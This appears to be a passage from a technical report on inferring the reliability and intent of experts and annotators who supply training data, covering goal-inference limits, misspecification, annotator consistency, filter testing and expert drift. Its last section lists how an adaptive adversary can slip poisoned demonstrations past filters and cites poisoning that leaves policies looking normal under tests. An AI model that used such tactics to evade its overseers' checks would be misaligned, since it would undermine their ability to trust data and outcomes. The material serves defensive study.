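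Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many of an annotator's labels a company would have to inspect to tell whether the annotator is careful. On three of four preference datasets, it would have to inspect between 100 and 500, even if the inspector knew how the wider population would vote on each pair, because many pairs were close calls. They suggest asking the annotator some questions twice. Someone who pays attention to 80% of questions, answers those the same way both times and guesses the rest will agree with themselves 90% of the time, while someone who always guesses will do so 50% of the time. This takes little extra work and requires no other experts, but it measures only consistency, so an expert who lies consistently would get a perfect score.

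Finally, the experts must not collude, because Dawid and Skene's model requires their errors to be independent given the true answer. In the example of the three doctors, suppose that doctor 1 is right 80% of the time, while doctors 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time and copy each other. Doctors 2 and 3 then agree on every scan, and each agrees with doctor 1 on 56% of them. The earlier calculation would give doctors 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and doctor 1 an accuracy of 56%, barely better than guessing.

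Shared biases can have the same effect as deliberate copying. A designer can check for correlated errors using questions with known answers. Two doctors who are each wrong on 40% of scans should both be wrong on about 16% if their errors are independent, but on 40% if they always give the same answer.

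## What behaviour cannot reveal about an expert's intent

The methods for comparing experts assume that everyone has the same goal. Without that assumption, a learner has to work out what each expert does, how competent they are and what they want, and answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose a doctor gives every patient drug B, although drug A cures twice as many. The doctor's policy is easy to learn, but the doctor may believe that B works better, may know that B is cheaper and care more about the budget, or may want the patients to stay ill. The prescriptions are the same in each case, so collecting more of them doesn't show which explanation is right.

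A comment on Stuart_Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) gives an even simpler example. People might like apples, or they might not like them but irrationally act as if they do, and their behaviour would be the same in both cases.

### One policy, many goals

The aim of inverse reinforcement learning is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what it can achieve when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe the person's goal as a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation. A planner *p*, which includes all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias, turns this goal into a policy. The learner's task is to recover *R* from the observed policy π = *p*(*R*).

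Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can for the learner. It already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and how the environment responds. Even so, it can explain the doctor in at least these ways:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Takes the action that scores highest | Prescribe B |
| Takes the action that scores lowest | Avoid prescribing B |
| Prescribes B whatever the goal | Any goal at all, including curing patients |

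The last row proves the general result that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. For any policy and any goal, there is a planner that ignores the goal and produces the policy.

The first two rows also illustrate a wider pattern. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each goal as *p* would treat its opposite. Then −*p* with the goal −*R* produces the same behaviour as *p* with the goal *R*. A rational person pursuing *R* therefore behaves the same as a perfectly anti-rational person pursuing −*R*. The sign ambiguity in TriTrust is the same problem, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

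Even a rational person's behaviour is ambiguous about their goal, but a learner can resolve most of the ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments. This doesn't work if the learner doesn't know the person's planner (how they turn goals into actions), because a planner that ignores the goal can produce any behaviour in any environment.

This ambiguity can cause large losses for a learner meant to serve the person's goal. Suppose the best possible policy scores 100 under *R* and the worst scores 0. A learner whose policy scores 70 falls short by 30 if the goal is *R*. If the goal is −*R*, the best policy is the one that scores 0 under *R*, so the learner falls short by 70. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. Whatever the learner does, some goal that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Results of this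 kind are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a learner without prior assumptions cannot be expected to do well.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, fails here, although it is the usual response to a no-free-lunch theorem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the goal.

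Running the planner on the goal produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the table comes close to this minimum. The program for the first row needs only the policy, a line that gives one point to whatever action the policy takes, and a line that picks the action with the most points.

A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of these people's behaviour would include every price they would pay, but it wouldn't show how much of each price was an error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people from different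 cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. They conclude that judgements about rationality contain a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

This part is an informal argument, and someone might still find a short program that separates mistakes from goals. Even if they did, simplicity couldn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because the reversed explanation only puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal, which barely lengthens the program.

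Other measures of simplicity do little better. Program length depends on the programming language, and the true explanation is the shortest in some language, but a designer would have to know that explanation already to choose the language. The explanations in the table are still among the simplest if running time is counted as well as length. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude these explanations, but it would not exclude a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

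### Assumptions from outside the data

People can still infer what someone wants despite the theorem, and they often agree about the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example is that most doctors want their patients to recover. This makes a false belief the most likely explanation for the doctor who always prescribes drug B, but no number of prescriptions could confirm the assumption.

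The expert models in earlier sections all rely on assumptions like this. Noisy rationality normally requires β to be positive, which excludes people who work against their own goals. The knowledge-and-helpfulness model needs a prior on helpfulness, and TriTrust needs reliable experts to outnumber adversarial ones. These assumptions may be sensible, but if one is wrong, the learner can fit the data perfectly and still misjudge the expert.

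### How wrong the expert model can be

Even a sensible assumption will be only roughly true, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a learner that assumes one link between goals and behaviour while the expert follows another. The learner sees the expert's complete policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed link. Skalse and Abate then measure the distance between this reward and the true one, which ranges from 0 if both rank all policies in the same order to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

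A learner that assumes noisy rationality can use the wrong positive value of β and still rank every policy correctly, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless found that a badly wrong β could do a lot of damage, probably because their learner had limited data. In a one-step choice, a β with the wrong sign reverses the inferred goal.

The learner can also be wrong about the form of the noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best policy, but it may misjudge the alternatives. If three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the expert takes the first 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the learner will conclude that the second and third are equally bad.

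People usually value a reward less if it comes later. Suppose a person values a payoff next year at 94% of the same payoff today, but the learner wrongly assumes 95%. The person's choices show that they value waiting for the later of two payoffs 1 unit more than taking the earlier one. The learner could explain this with payoffs of 189 today and 200 next year, because 95% of 200 is 190. At the person's real rate, however, the later payoff would be worth only 188. A learner that accepts these payoffs and then uses the correct rate will conclude that the person should take the money today, even though the person prefers to wait.

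The learner might instead infer payoffs of 0 today and about 1.05 next year, which fit the same choices and cause no such reversal. But Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least about 0.5 away from the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what the actions do. This is a serious problem for the learners in this report, which often start out unsure which world they are in.

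Very small errors in the observed policy can matter too. If a noisily rational person with β = 1 values one action 0.02 more than another, they pick it 50.5% of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would pick it 49.5% of the time. A learner would need about 40,000 choices to be reasonably sure which action they prefer.

Even with a correct model of the expert, a learner may not be able to apply the goal it infers in a new environment, a problem described in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Suppose an action always leads to a coin toss between two prizes. From the expert's choices, the learner can infer the average value of the prizes but not the value of either one. If the action later leads to the first prize every time, the learner can't tell whether the expert would still want to take it.

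These are worst-case results, in which a single badly inferred goal breaks the guarantee. Most goals that people actually have may be easier to infer. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the learner to plausible goals, but this requires the true goal to be among them. They are also sceptical of the more reassuring results by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, which measure the numerical distance between rewards, because two sets of tiny rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

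### Bad luck, ignorance and malice

A learner that sees only outcomes has even less evidence of an expert's intent. Suppose the better of two drugs cures 80% of patients and the worse one 40%, and the learner sees only how many of a doctor's patients recover. For four kinds of doctor, the table gives the probability of each recovery record relative to its probability under the malicious doctor.

| Doctor | Expected cure rate | 5 cures in 10 patients | 40 cures in 100 patients |
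|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the better drug | 80% | 0.13 | 3 × 10^−17 |
| Picks at random for each patient | 60% | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Sincerely believes the worse drug is better | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Knowingly gives the worse drug | 40% | 1 | 1 |

After ten patients, the doctor could still plausibly be a good one who has been unlucky. After 100, the learner can rule out bad luck and random guessing, but it can never tell the last two doctors apart. Seeing the prescriptions wouldn't help, because both doctors always prescribe the same drug.

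Even the conclusion about luck depends on knowing the cure rates. If the better drug might cure only 40% of patients, the doctor could be doing as well as anyone can. The two-world example had the same problem, since a 55% success rate fitted a careless expert in one world and a fairly good one in the other.

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can mistake ignorance for a preference. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may have a false belief about it, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

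They also simulated a learner observing Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner, which also considered the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate tedium, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

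A model can predict an expert's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the expert's intent. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that has the right goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily predict fewer days correctly.

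### Evidence that separates error from malice

The learner's own trials or trusted data can show that drug A works better. The learner then knows that the doctor is prescribing the wrong drug and that the low cure rate isn't due to bad luck or a difficult disease. But the doctor may never have seen this evidence, so the learner still can't tell why the doctor prescribes the wrong drug.

The next step is therefore to find out what the doctor knew, or to make sure that they know. Suppose the learner starts with a 5% probability that the doctor is malicious and 95% that they are sincerely mistaken. Someone then shows the doctor convincing trial results. A sincere doctor has a 10% chance of continuing to prescribe B anyway, and a malicious one has a 95% chance. If the doctor continues, the probability of malice rises from 5% to 33%. If the same thing happens with a second, unrelated drug, it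 rises to 83%. This calculation treats the two refusals as independent, so it would overestimate the probability of malice for a sincere doctor who is stubborn about everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker game shows why an expert's knowledge matters when inferring her intent. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because of his confidence. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she knew that Bob's hand was weak, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win.

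Some choices are much more informative than others, even if nobody gives the expert new information. For example, a learner may be trying to distinguish a mistaken expert who shares its goal and is noisily rational with β = 1 from an adversarial expert with β = −1.

| How much worse the bad option is | Mistaken expert picks it | Adversarial expert picks it | Odds in favour of malice if the expert picks it |
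|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 20 to 1 |

An honest person should make fewer accidental mistakes when the consequences are more serious, whereas a saboteur then has the most reason to choose badly. A designer can try to tell them apart by looking at choices where one option is much worse and a competent person would find this obvious. If it isn't obvious, a sincere false belief could lead to the same bad choice. A saboteur may also avoid obvious mistakes for fear of being caught, so a clean record on these choices is weaker evidence of honesty than a bad record is of malice.

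If the expert is a computer program, the designer may be able to examine how it reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code makes her goal fairly clear, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. This is much harder to establish for a trained neural network or a human brain.

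The theorem still applies to all of these tests, because they assume that people who know the facts tend to act on them in a way that serves their goals. A doctor who keeps prescribing B after seeing the trial results could be trying to save money, but a planner that prescribes B whatever the goal would do the same. The tests are useful because this assumption is much weaker, and easier to defend, than assuming from the start that the doctor means well.

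### When the learner needs to know the intent

Often the learner doesn't need to know why an expert is wrong. If it has its own measure of success, as in a bandit problem where it observes the payoffs, it can find the best action without learning anything about the expert's goal. Skalse and Abate likewise note that when a learner infers someone's goal only to imitate them, the inferred goal doesn't have to be the real one as long as it improves the imitation.

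| What the learner wants to do | What it needs to know about the expert |
|---|---|
| Weigh or reject samples gathered under unchanged conditions | How often the expert is right in each kind of case |
| Invert the expert's choices under unchanged conditions | That the expert is reliably wrong |
| Predict how the expert will behave with better information | Whether the expert is mistaken or adversarial |
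| Pursue the expert's goal in new situations | The goal itself |

The learner can safely reject the prescriptions for drug B, or reverse them if there are only two drugs, whether the doctor is mistaken or malicious. The difference matters once the expert learns more, as with the informant who was allowed to look under the cups. If the hospital runs a training course, a mistaken doctor will probably start prescribing A, and a learner that keeps reversing the prescriptions will then choose the wrong drug.

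A negative trust parameter is therefore a good reason to reverse an expert's labels, but it is not evidence that the expert meant harm. A hospital or company deciding whether to retrain or dismiss the expert needs the kind of evidence described above.

### Dissent that is neither error nor malice

In the cases so far, the question had a right answer, which the expert either missed or avoided. But preference labels often concern questions on which reasonable people disagree. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts to an AI system were, and chose prompts that were likely to divide opinion. Much of the disagreement depended systematically on traits such as people's education and experience of toxic content, and on how these traits interacted with the content of the prompt.

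Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings in the study of inconsistent annotators mentioned in the first section. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

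The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale, so removing them would make the remaining group stricter. This should raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because the 13 points are the gap between the two halves. The paper's main text reports that the majority verdict flips on 18.6% of prompts, but this appears too high based on its appendix. In simulated panels of five people judging 150 prompts, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. The published figure seems to combine the two, which total 18.7% of the prompts. Dropping the inconsistent annotators would then flip about 11% of verdicts.

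Even 11% is a large effect for a step that looks like routine cleaning, and the people removed may not have been careless. Suppose each theme contains both mild and severe prompts. One annotator rates every mild prompt 10 and every severe one 90. Their ratings vary as much within themes as between them, so their ratio is about 1. Another annotator ignores severity, rating everything about self-harm 90 and everything about privacy 10, and gets a ratio of 0. The filter would remove the first annotator, who arguably paid more attention, and keep the second. This may partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators were more lenient, since they may have been judging the specific request in each prompt.

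Some of the inconsistency was real. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. In a second dataset, someone rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, because the person probably had no opinion to report. They distinguish these from opinions formed on the spot, errors caused by a confusing task, and genuine preferences.

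The study found no separate group of bad annotators. Inconsistency varied smoothly across people, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. The study did not test whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the trained model.

Repeating some questions word for word is a fairer test of consistency than comparing different prompts on one theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. But a consistent minority answer may be a mistake or a disagreement, and the test can't detect annotators who interpret the question differently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be perfectly consistent.

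Whether an annotator's dissent counts as an error depends on why the designers asked for people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes several reasons. If annotators are standing in for the designers, any departure from what the designers would have said is an error, and the designers may overrule it. If annotators are providing evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, disagreement suggests that someone is wrong. If the evidence is about what a community finds offensive, however, the disagreement is part of what the designers want to measure. If annotators represent the public and have some authority to decide how a system should behave, a minority vote is not an error, even though it loses.

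Designers must choose whether to treat labels as answers to a factual question or as expressions of a community's views. This choice is a normative assumption that they can't infer from the labels, and it affects what the learner should do with a split vote. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful. If the question is factual, the learner might reasonably train on the majority verdict and give the other 40 less weight. If the aim is to represent a community's views, it should train on the 60–40 split and give the dissenters full weight.

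## Testing the filter against experts who change or adapt

Once designers have decided what counts as an error, they need to know how well the learner's filter detects errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 demonstrations are bad, and the filter discards 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. That removes 45 bad demonstrations and 95 good ones, so only 45 of the 140 discarded demonstrations, or 32%, are bad.

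This happens because good demonstrations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate on the good ones produces many wrong rejections. If 400 of the 1,000 were bad, the same filter would discard 360 bad demonstrations and 60 good ones, so 86% of its rejections would be correct.

### When wrong rejections are acceptable

In the first case, 860 demonstrations remain and only five are bad, so the contamination share falls from 5% to 0.6%. The filter also discards a tenth of the good data. That is usually worthwhile if good demonstrations are plentiful and similar to one another, and a few bad ones could do serious damage. In one version of the two-world example, the naive learner's tipping point was 3.4%, so this filter would bring contamination from above that point to below it.

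Discarding 95 good demonstrations is a bad trade if they are not a random tenth of the good ones. Suppose only 40 demonstrations show how to recover from a skid. The filter might discard them all because they look unusual.

The tradeoff also depends on what happens to the rejected samples. Ignoring them loses 95 good demonstrations, but inverting them would turn those 95 into bad ones. A company that treated every rejection as proof of bad work would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

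### Checking the expert model

To measure these error rates, the designer needs trusted data that was not used to build the filter, and a lot of it when faults are rare. A random sample of 100 demonstrations would contain about five bad ones, and a filter that caught four of them could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 99%. The designer can find more bad samples by inspecting what the filter flagged, but must also inspect some of what it accepted to find the ones it missed.

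Trusted data can also show whether reliability estimates are the right size, as well as in the right order. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that estimates one reliability number per annotator while training a language model. The method ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests with known reliabilities. On four tasks with several possible answers, it put the reliable annotator between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true value of 0.9, but on a task with two options its estimate was only 0.28. Such estimates would be good enough for choosing between annotators, but not for setting a threshold below which to discard them.

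When the experts are annotators, the designer can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest. In their test with 90 annotators, some hidden questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary comparisons better separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

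An expert model should make predictions before the data arrive. If it predicts that an expert will be right 90% of the time and the expert gets 78 of the next 100 checked cases right, the result is four standard errors below the prediction. The designer should check different kinds of case separately, because errors in the predictions can cancel out in the overall average. An expert who is right on 98% of easy cases and 66% of hard ones still averages 90% if three quarters of the cases are easy.

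A model can pass this test even if its explanation is wrong. In the two-world example, a careless expert in one world can succeed exactly as often as a flawless expert in the other.

### Real errors and simulated noise

Researchers often test filters by adding random errors to clean data, so that they know which samples are bad. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared such errors with real ones. They paid online workers to label 50,000 small images, collecting three labels for each. They then generated artificial errors that confused the same categories as often as the workers did, but did not depend on how hard each image was to identify.

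On the noisiest set of labels, 40% of which were wrong, ordinary training produced a classifier that was 9 percentage points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones. The workers' mistakes were concentrated on misleading images, and the network learned them more easily. The gap varied by method. It was only 0.3 points for one method designed for noisy labels, and another was 1.6 points more accurate with the human errors. On a second dataset with 100 categories, the gaps were small, and accuracy was sometimes higher with human errors and sometimes with artificial ones.

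Some of the labels counted as errors were also arguably correct. For several pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label was "flatfish" and the worker's was "man".

Artificial noise is sometimes a fair substitute for human errors. *LARP* (2025), which studies how much performance is lost by using one filter for many different learners, got similar results with uniform random errors and with one of Wei and colleagues' sets of human labels. But a designer can't know in advance whether the substitution will work. *FNBench* (2025) therefore tests artificial, human and systematic errors separately. If human errors aren't available, a simulation can at least make annotators' errors correlated on difficult items, as *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) does.

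Testing with the wrong kind of noise can also lead to a false conclusion. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reported weak results with the robot-hand labels, most of which contradicted the true reward. To explain these results, it added artificial errors to the labels for a simulated four-legged robot. All the methods got worse as the error rate approached 50%, but this can't show that the human labellers made the same kind of errors.

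### The trained policy is the deciding test

A filter can be good at detecting bad demonstrations without improving the policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. Each filter kept the 60 demonstrations it scored highest. The detection score in the table is the chance that a filter ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

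| Training data | Detection score | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 demonstrations | – | 3.3% |
| Chosen by when the gripper opened | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Chosen by similarity to the average good path | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Chosen by smoothness and gripper timing together | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Only the 16 good demonstrations | – | 93.3% |

The best detector led to one of the worst policies. According to Bedi, this happened because the detector made fine distinctions among the bad demonstrations and kept those in which the gripper opened a little later.

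This is an extreme case because every filter had to keep 60 demonstrations when only 16 were good, so even a perfect one would have kept 44 bad ones. Under these conditions, swapping a few demonstrations could probably determine whether the policy worked. The study also covers only one task and one fault, with three training runs per filter.

Bedi also found that detection scores can be misleading when recordings differ in length. Five filters at first seemed to detect the fault perfectly, because the bad recordings ran for 500 steps and the good ones for about 325. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, one of the five did worse than guessing.

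*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) used a simpler simulator, made 40% of the demonstrations bad and trained every policy on the same number of demonstrations. When the faults were shaky or incomplete movements, a filter that looked for unusual actions had a detection score of 0.97 and raised the success rate from 55% to 71%, close to the 72% achieved with clean data. When the fault was again an early release, the same filter scored 0.54 and didn't help. The best filter for that fault, which compared the robot's path with similar paths, raised the success rate from 36% to 48%, still below the 63% achieved with clean data.

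Comparing each path with an average worked well in the first study but hardly helped in the second, probably because the first study averaged known good demonstrations and the second averaged the contaminated pool.

Filtering can also work on faults that were not introduced deliberately. According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), policies trained on a filtered set of mixed-quality human demonstrations consistently outperformed policies trained on the full set, and came close to policies trained on the demonstrations that were actually best.

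A designer should therefore compare the filtered policy with one trained on all the data, one trained after removing the same number of samples at random, and one trained on the trusted data alone. The comparison needs about 200 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. CUPID builds the policy's performance into the filter by tracing successes and failures in use back to individual demonstrations (Agia, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026).

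### Experts who change

A filter that passes all these tests may still fail later, because experts get tired, gain experience or change their minds. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites research in which annotators became less consistent over time, and other work in which their data improved as their skills grew.

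Suppose an expert supplies 200 good samples and then 20 bad ones, and the learner can check each one. If the learner assumes that reliability is fixed and starts from a flat prior, its estimate of the expert's reliability is still (200 + 1) / (220 + 2), or about 0.91, after 20 bad samples in a row.

One remedy is to discount old evidence. After each sample, the learner multiplies its counts of good and bad samples, including the newest, by 0.9. The 200 good samples then count as about 1.1, and the 20 bad ones as 7.9. The estimate is (1.1 + 1) / (9 + 2), or about 0.19. The estimate now rests on roughly ten samples' worth of evidence, however long the record is.

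The next table shows the effect of different discounts. The last column gives the typical random variation in the estimate for a steady expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Discount per sample | Estimate after the 20 bad samples | Bad samples in a row before it falls below 0.5 | Typical variation for a steady expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 201 | ±0.02 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 63 | ±0.02 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 14 | ±0.04 |
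| 10% | 0.19 | 7 | ±0.06 |

With a 10% discount, the prior also permanently influences the estimate, which averages 0.83 instead of 0.90 for the steady expert. A heavy discount suits experts who can change suddenly and whose work is easy to check. If changes are slow, a 1% discount is probably better.

If an expert changes in a regular way, such as tiring during a shift, the learner can anticipate it. Mou and colleagues built a system that either labels an image itself or passes it to an expert. The system learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and also receives the expert's recent results. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators, it was more accurate than a system that assumed fixed reliability, scoring 93.7% against 90.4%, 93.7% against 91.5%, and 94.8% against 93.9%.

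When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Each annotator gave only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the expert's usual behaviour. When the expert behaved as in training, withholding their recent results reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. The recent results mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but they still added only 0.58 points in the case the paper highlights.

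The system can measure an expert's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them. If it stops passing cases to a tired expert, it can't detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still passing on a few cases to check. A learner that rejects an expert's data has the same problem and should keep checking a small sample of that data.

### When the expert is still learning

Some experts change because they are still learning the task. A fixed-reliability model would count their early experiments as mistakes. Petriconi and colleagues use only such a learner's actions to recover its current, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how much better one action is than another.

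They start with a learner that takes action *a* with probability

*q*(*a*) = *v*((μ(*a*) − κ) / σ(*a*)).

Here μ(*a*) is the payoff the learner expects from the action, σ(*a*) is its uncertainty about that payoff, and *v* is a known function that rises from 0 to 1. The number κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried each action but not on the rewards it received, so the observer can calculate σ from the actions, given the learner's starting uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards. Reversing *v* then gives the believed gap between actions A and B:

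μ(A) − μ(B) = σ(A) *v*⁻¹(*q*(A)) − σ(B) *v*⁻¹(*q*(B)).

The unknown κ cancels out. Suppose *v* is the cumulative normal distribution, and the learner chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. If its uncertainties are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, its choices imply that it believes A is better by about 0.08. If both uncertainties are ten times larger, as they might be early on, the same choices imply a gap of about 0.8.

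The method works only while the learner is still exploring. If the observer estimates a probability of 0.1% as 0.2%, the resulting error is about 80 times larger than if it estimates 40% as 40.1%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner tries an alternative to its most common action and both have a reasonable chance of being chosen. A stricter threshold gives more stable estimates but leaves fewer rounds.

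The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, which it can't do from one action. One option is to watch a learner that updates only between batches and count the learner's choices within each batch. Larger batches give better estimates but make the learner slower to adapt.

The simulations used four actions with average payoffs between 0 and 1. In tests with batches of 500 to 2,000 rounds, stricter thresholds had the expected effect. Other tests applied the method to Thompson sampling and two other learning rules that follow the formula only approximately. The error on usable rounds levelled off above zero. The paper's overall measure of error kept falling, but it counts all other rounds as zero, so much of the fall comes from the learner settling on one action. These tests gave the observer the exact probabilities, which it would rarely have in practice.

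Recovering the true payoffs is much harder, because a good learner soon stops trying poor actions. For such learners, Petriconi and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error that shrinks only as 1/√(log *T*) over *T* rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million would reduce the bound by just 29%.

A filter could use the inferred beliefs to distinguish sensible exploration from incompetence. But the method assumes that the learner is honestly trying to find the best action. If the learner is only pretending to explore, the method may infer beliefs the learner doesn't hold.

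### Experts who know about the filter

A common filter estimates how probable a demonstration would be if a competent expert had produced it, and rejects it if the probability is too low. It measures how typical the behaviour is, not how useful it is to the learner. In most situations, a competent expert might take any of several actions, some of which are worse to learn from than others. A hostile expert can deliberately choose the worse ones and stay within the normal range. Most steps in a long demonstration are also routine, so they can dominate the overall score. A stricter threshold would catch more misleading demonstrations but would also discard more good data.

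An expert who adapts to the filter can strain several assumptions that methods in earlier sections depend on:

| Assumption | How an adaptive expert strains it |
|---|---|
| Bad samples look unusual | Keeps close to ordinary behaviour |
| Work on checked samples is like work on the rest | Takes care only where someone may be checking |
| Reliability is steady | Earns trust first and misuses it later |
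| Reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones | Supplies data under several names |
| The record of outcomes is complete | Leaves some outcomes out |

Discounting old evidence helps with the third assumption, but it also makes trust easier to regain. With the 10% discount, the expert who supplied 20 bad samples needs only six good ones to bring the estimate back above 0.5. A designer could require more evidence to restore trust than to withdraw it.

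Even annotators who mean no harm may adapt if the test affects their pay. In a model by Liu and colleagues, annotators choose how much effort to make and get a bonus for passing a test of hidden questions. If the pass mark is 80% and there are 100 hidden questions, an annotator with 85% accuracy has about a 93% chance of passing. With 1,000 questions, an annotator with 82% accuracy has a slightly better chance. A longer test therefore lets annotators make less effort, as long as their accuracy stays just above the pass mark. The company can still get the quality it wants by adjusting the pass mark and the bonus, but the test result is then much less certain than would be expected from standard statistics.

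*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) describes an early defence designed to keep the good parts of tampered demonstrations. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft. The method split each demonstration into two or three parts and compared the actions and path shape in each part with those in trusted demonstrations. It accepted parts that were similar enough, along with any that earned nearly as much reward as the trusted ones. It then trained a separate policy for each part of the task and joined the policies.

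The classifier labelled partial demonstrations correctly about 70% of the time. When an adversary had altered the last part of 90% of the demonstrations, the method raised the median reward from 128 to 276 in the mildest case and from −528 to 269 in the worst. In the worst case, it rejected every altered part and so learned from the trusted data alone, which also gave 269. Keeping the good halves added little reward on this task. Without the reward rule, the method mistakenly discarded at least half of the usable material in some tests, but rewards changed by only 1% to 3%.

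Dasgupta fixed the attacks in advance and warns that a smart adversary would probably design new ones to get past the classifier. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the classifier handles adversaries who adapt.

Standard performance tests may not reveal such an adversary either. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) found in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that a policy trained on poisoned demonstrations can perform almost normally in these tests while being seriously compromised.

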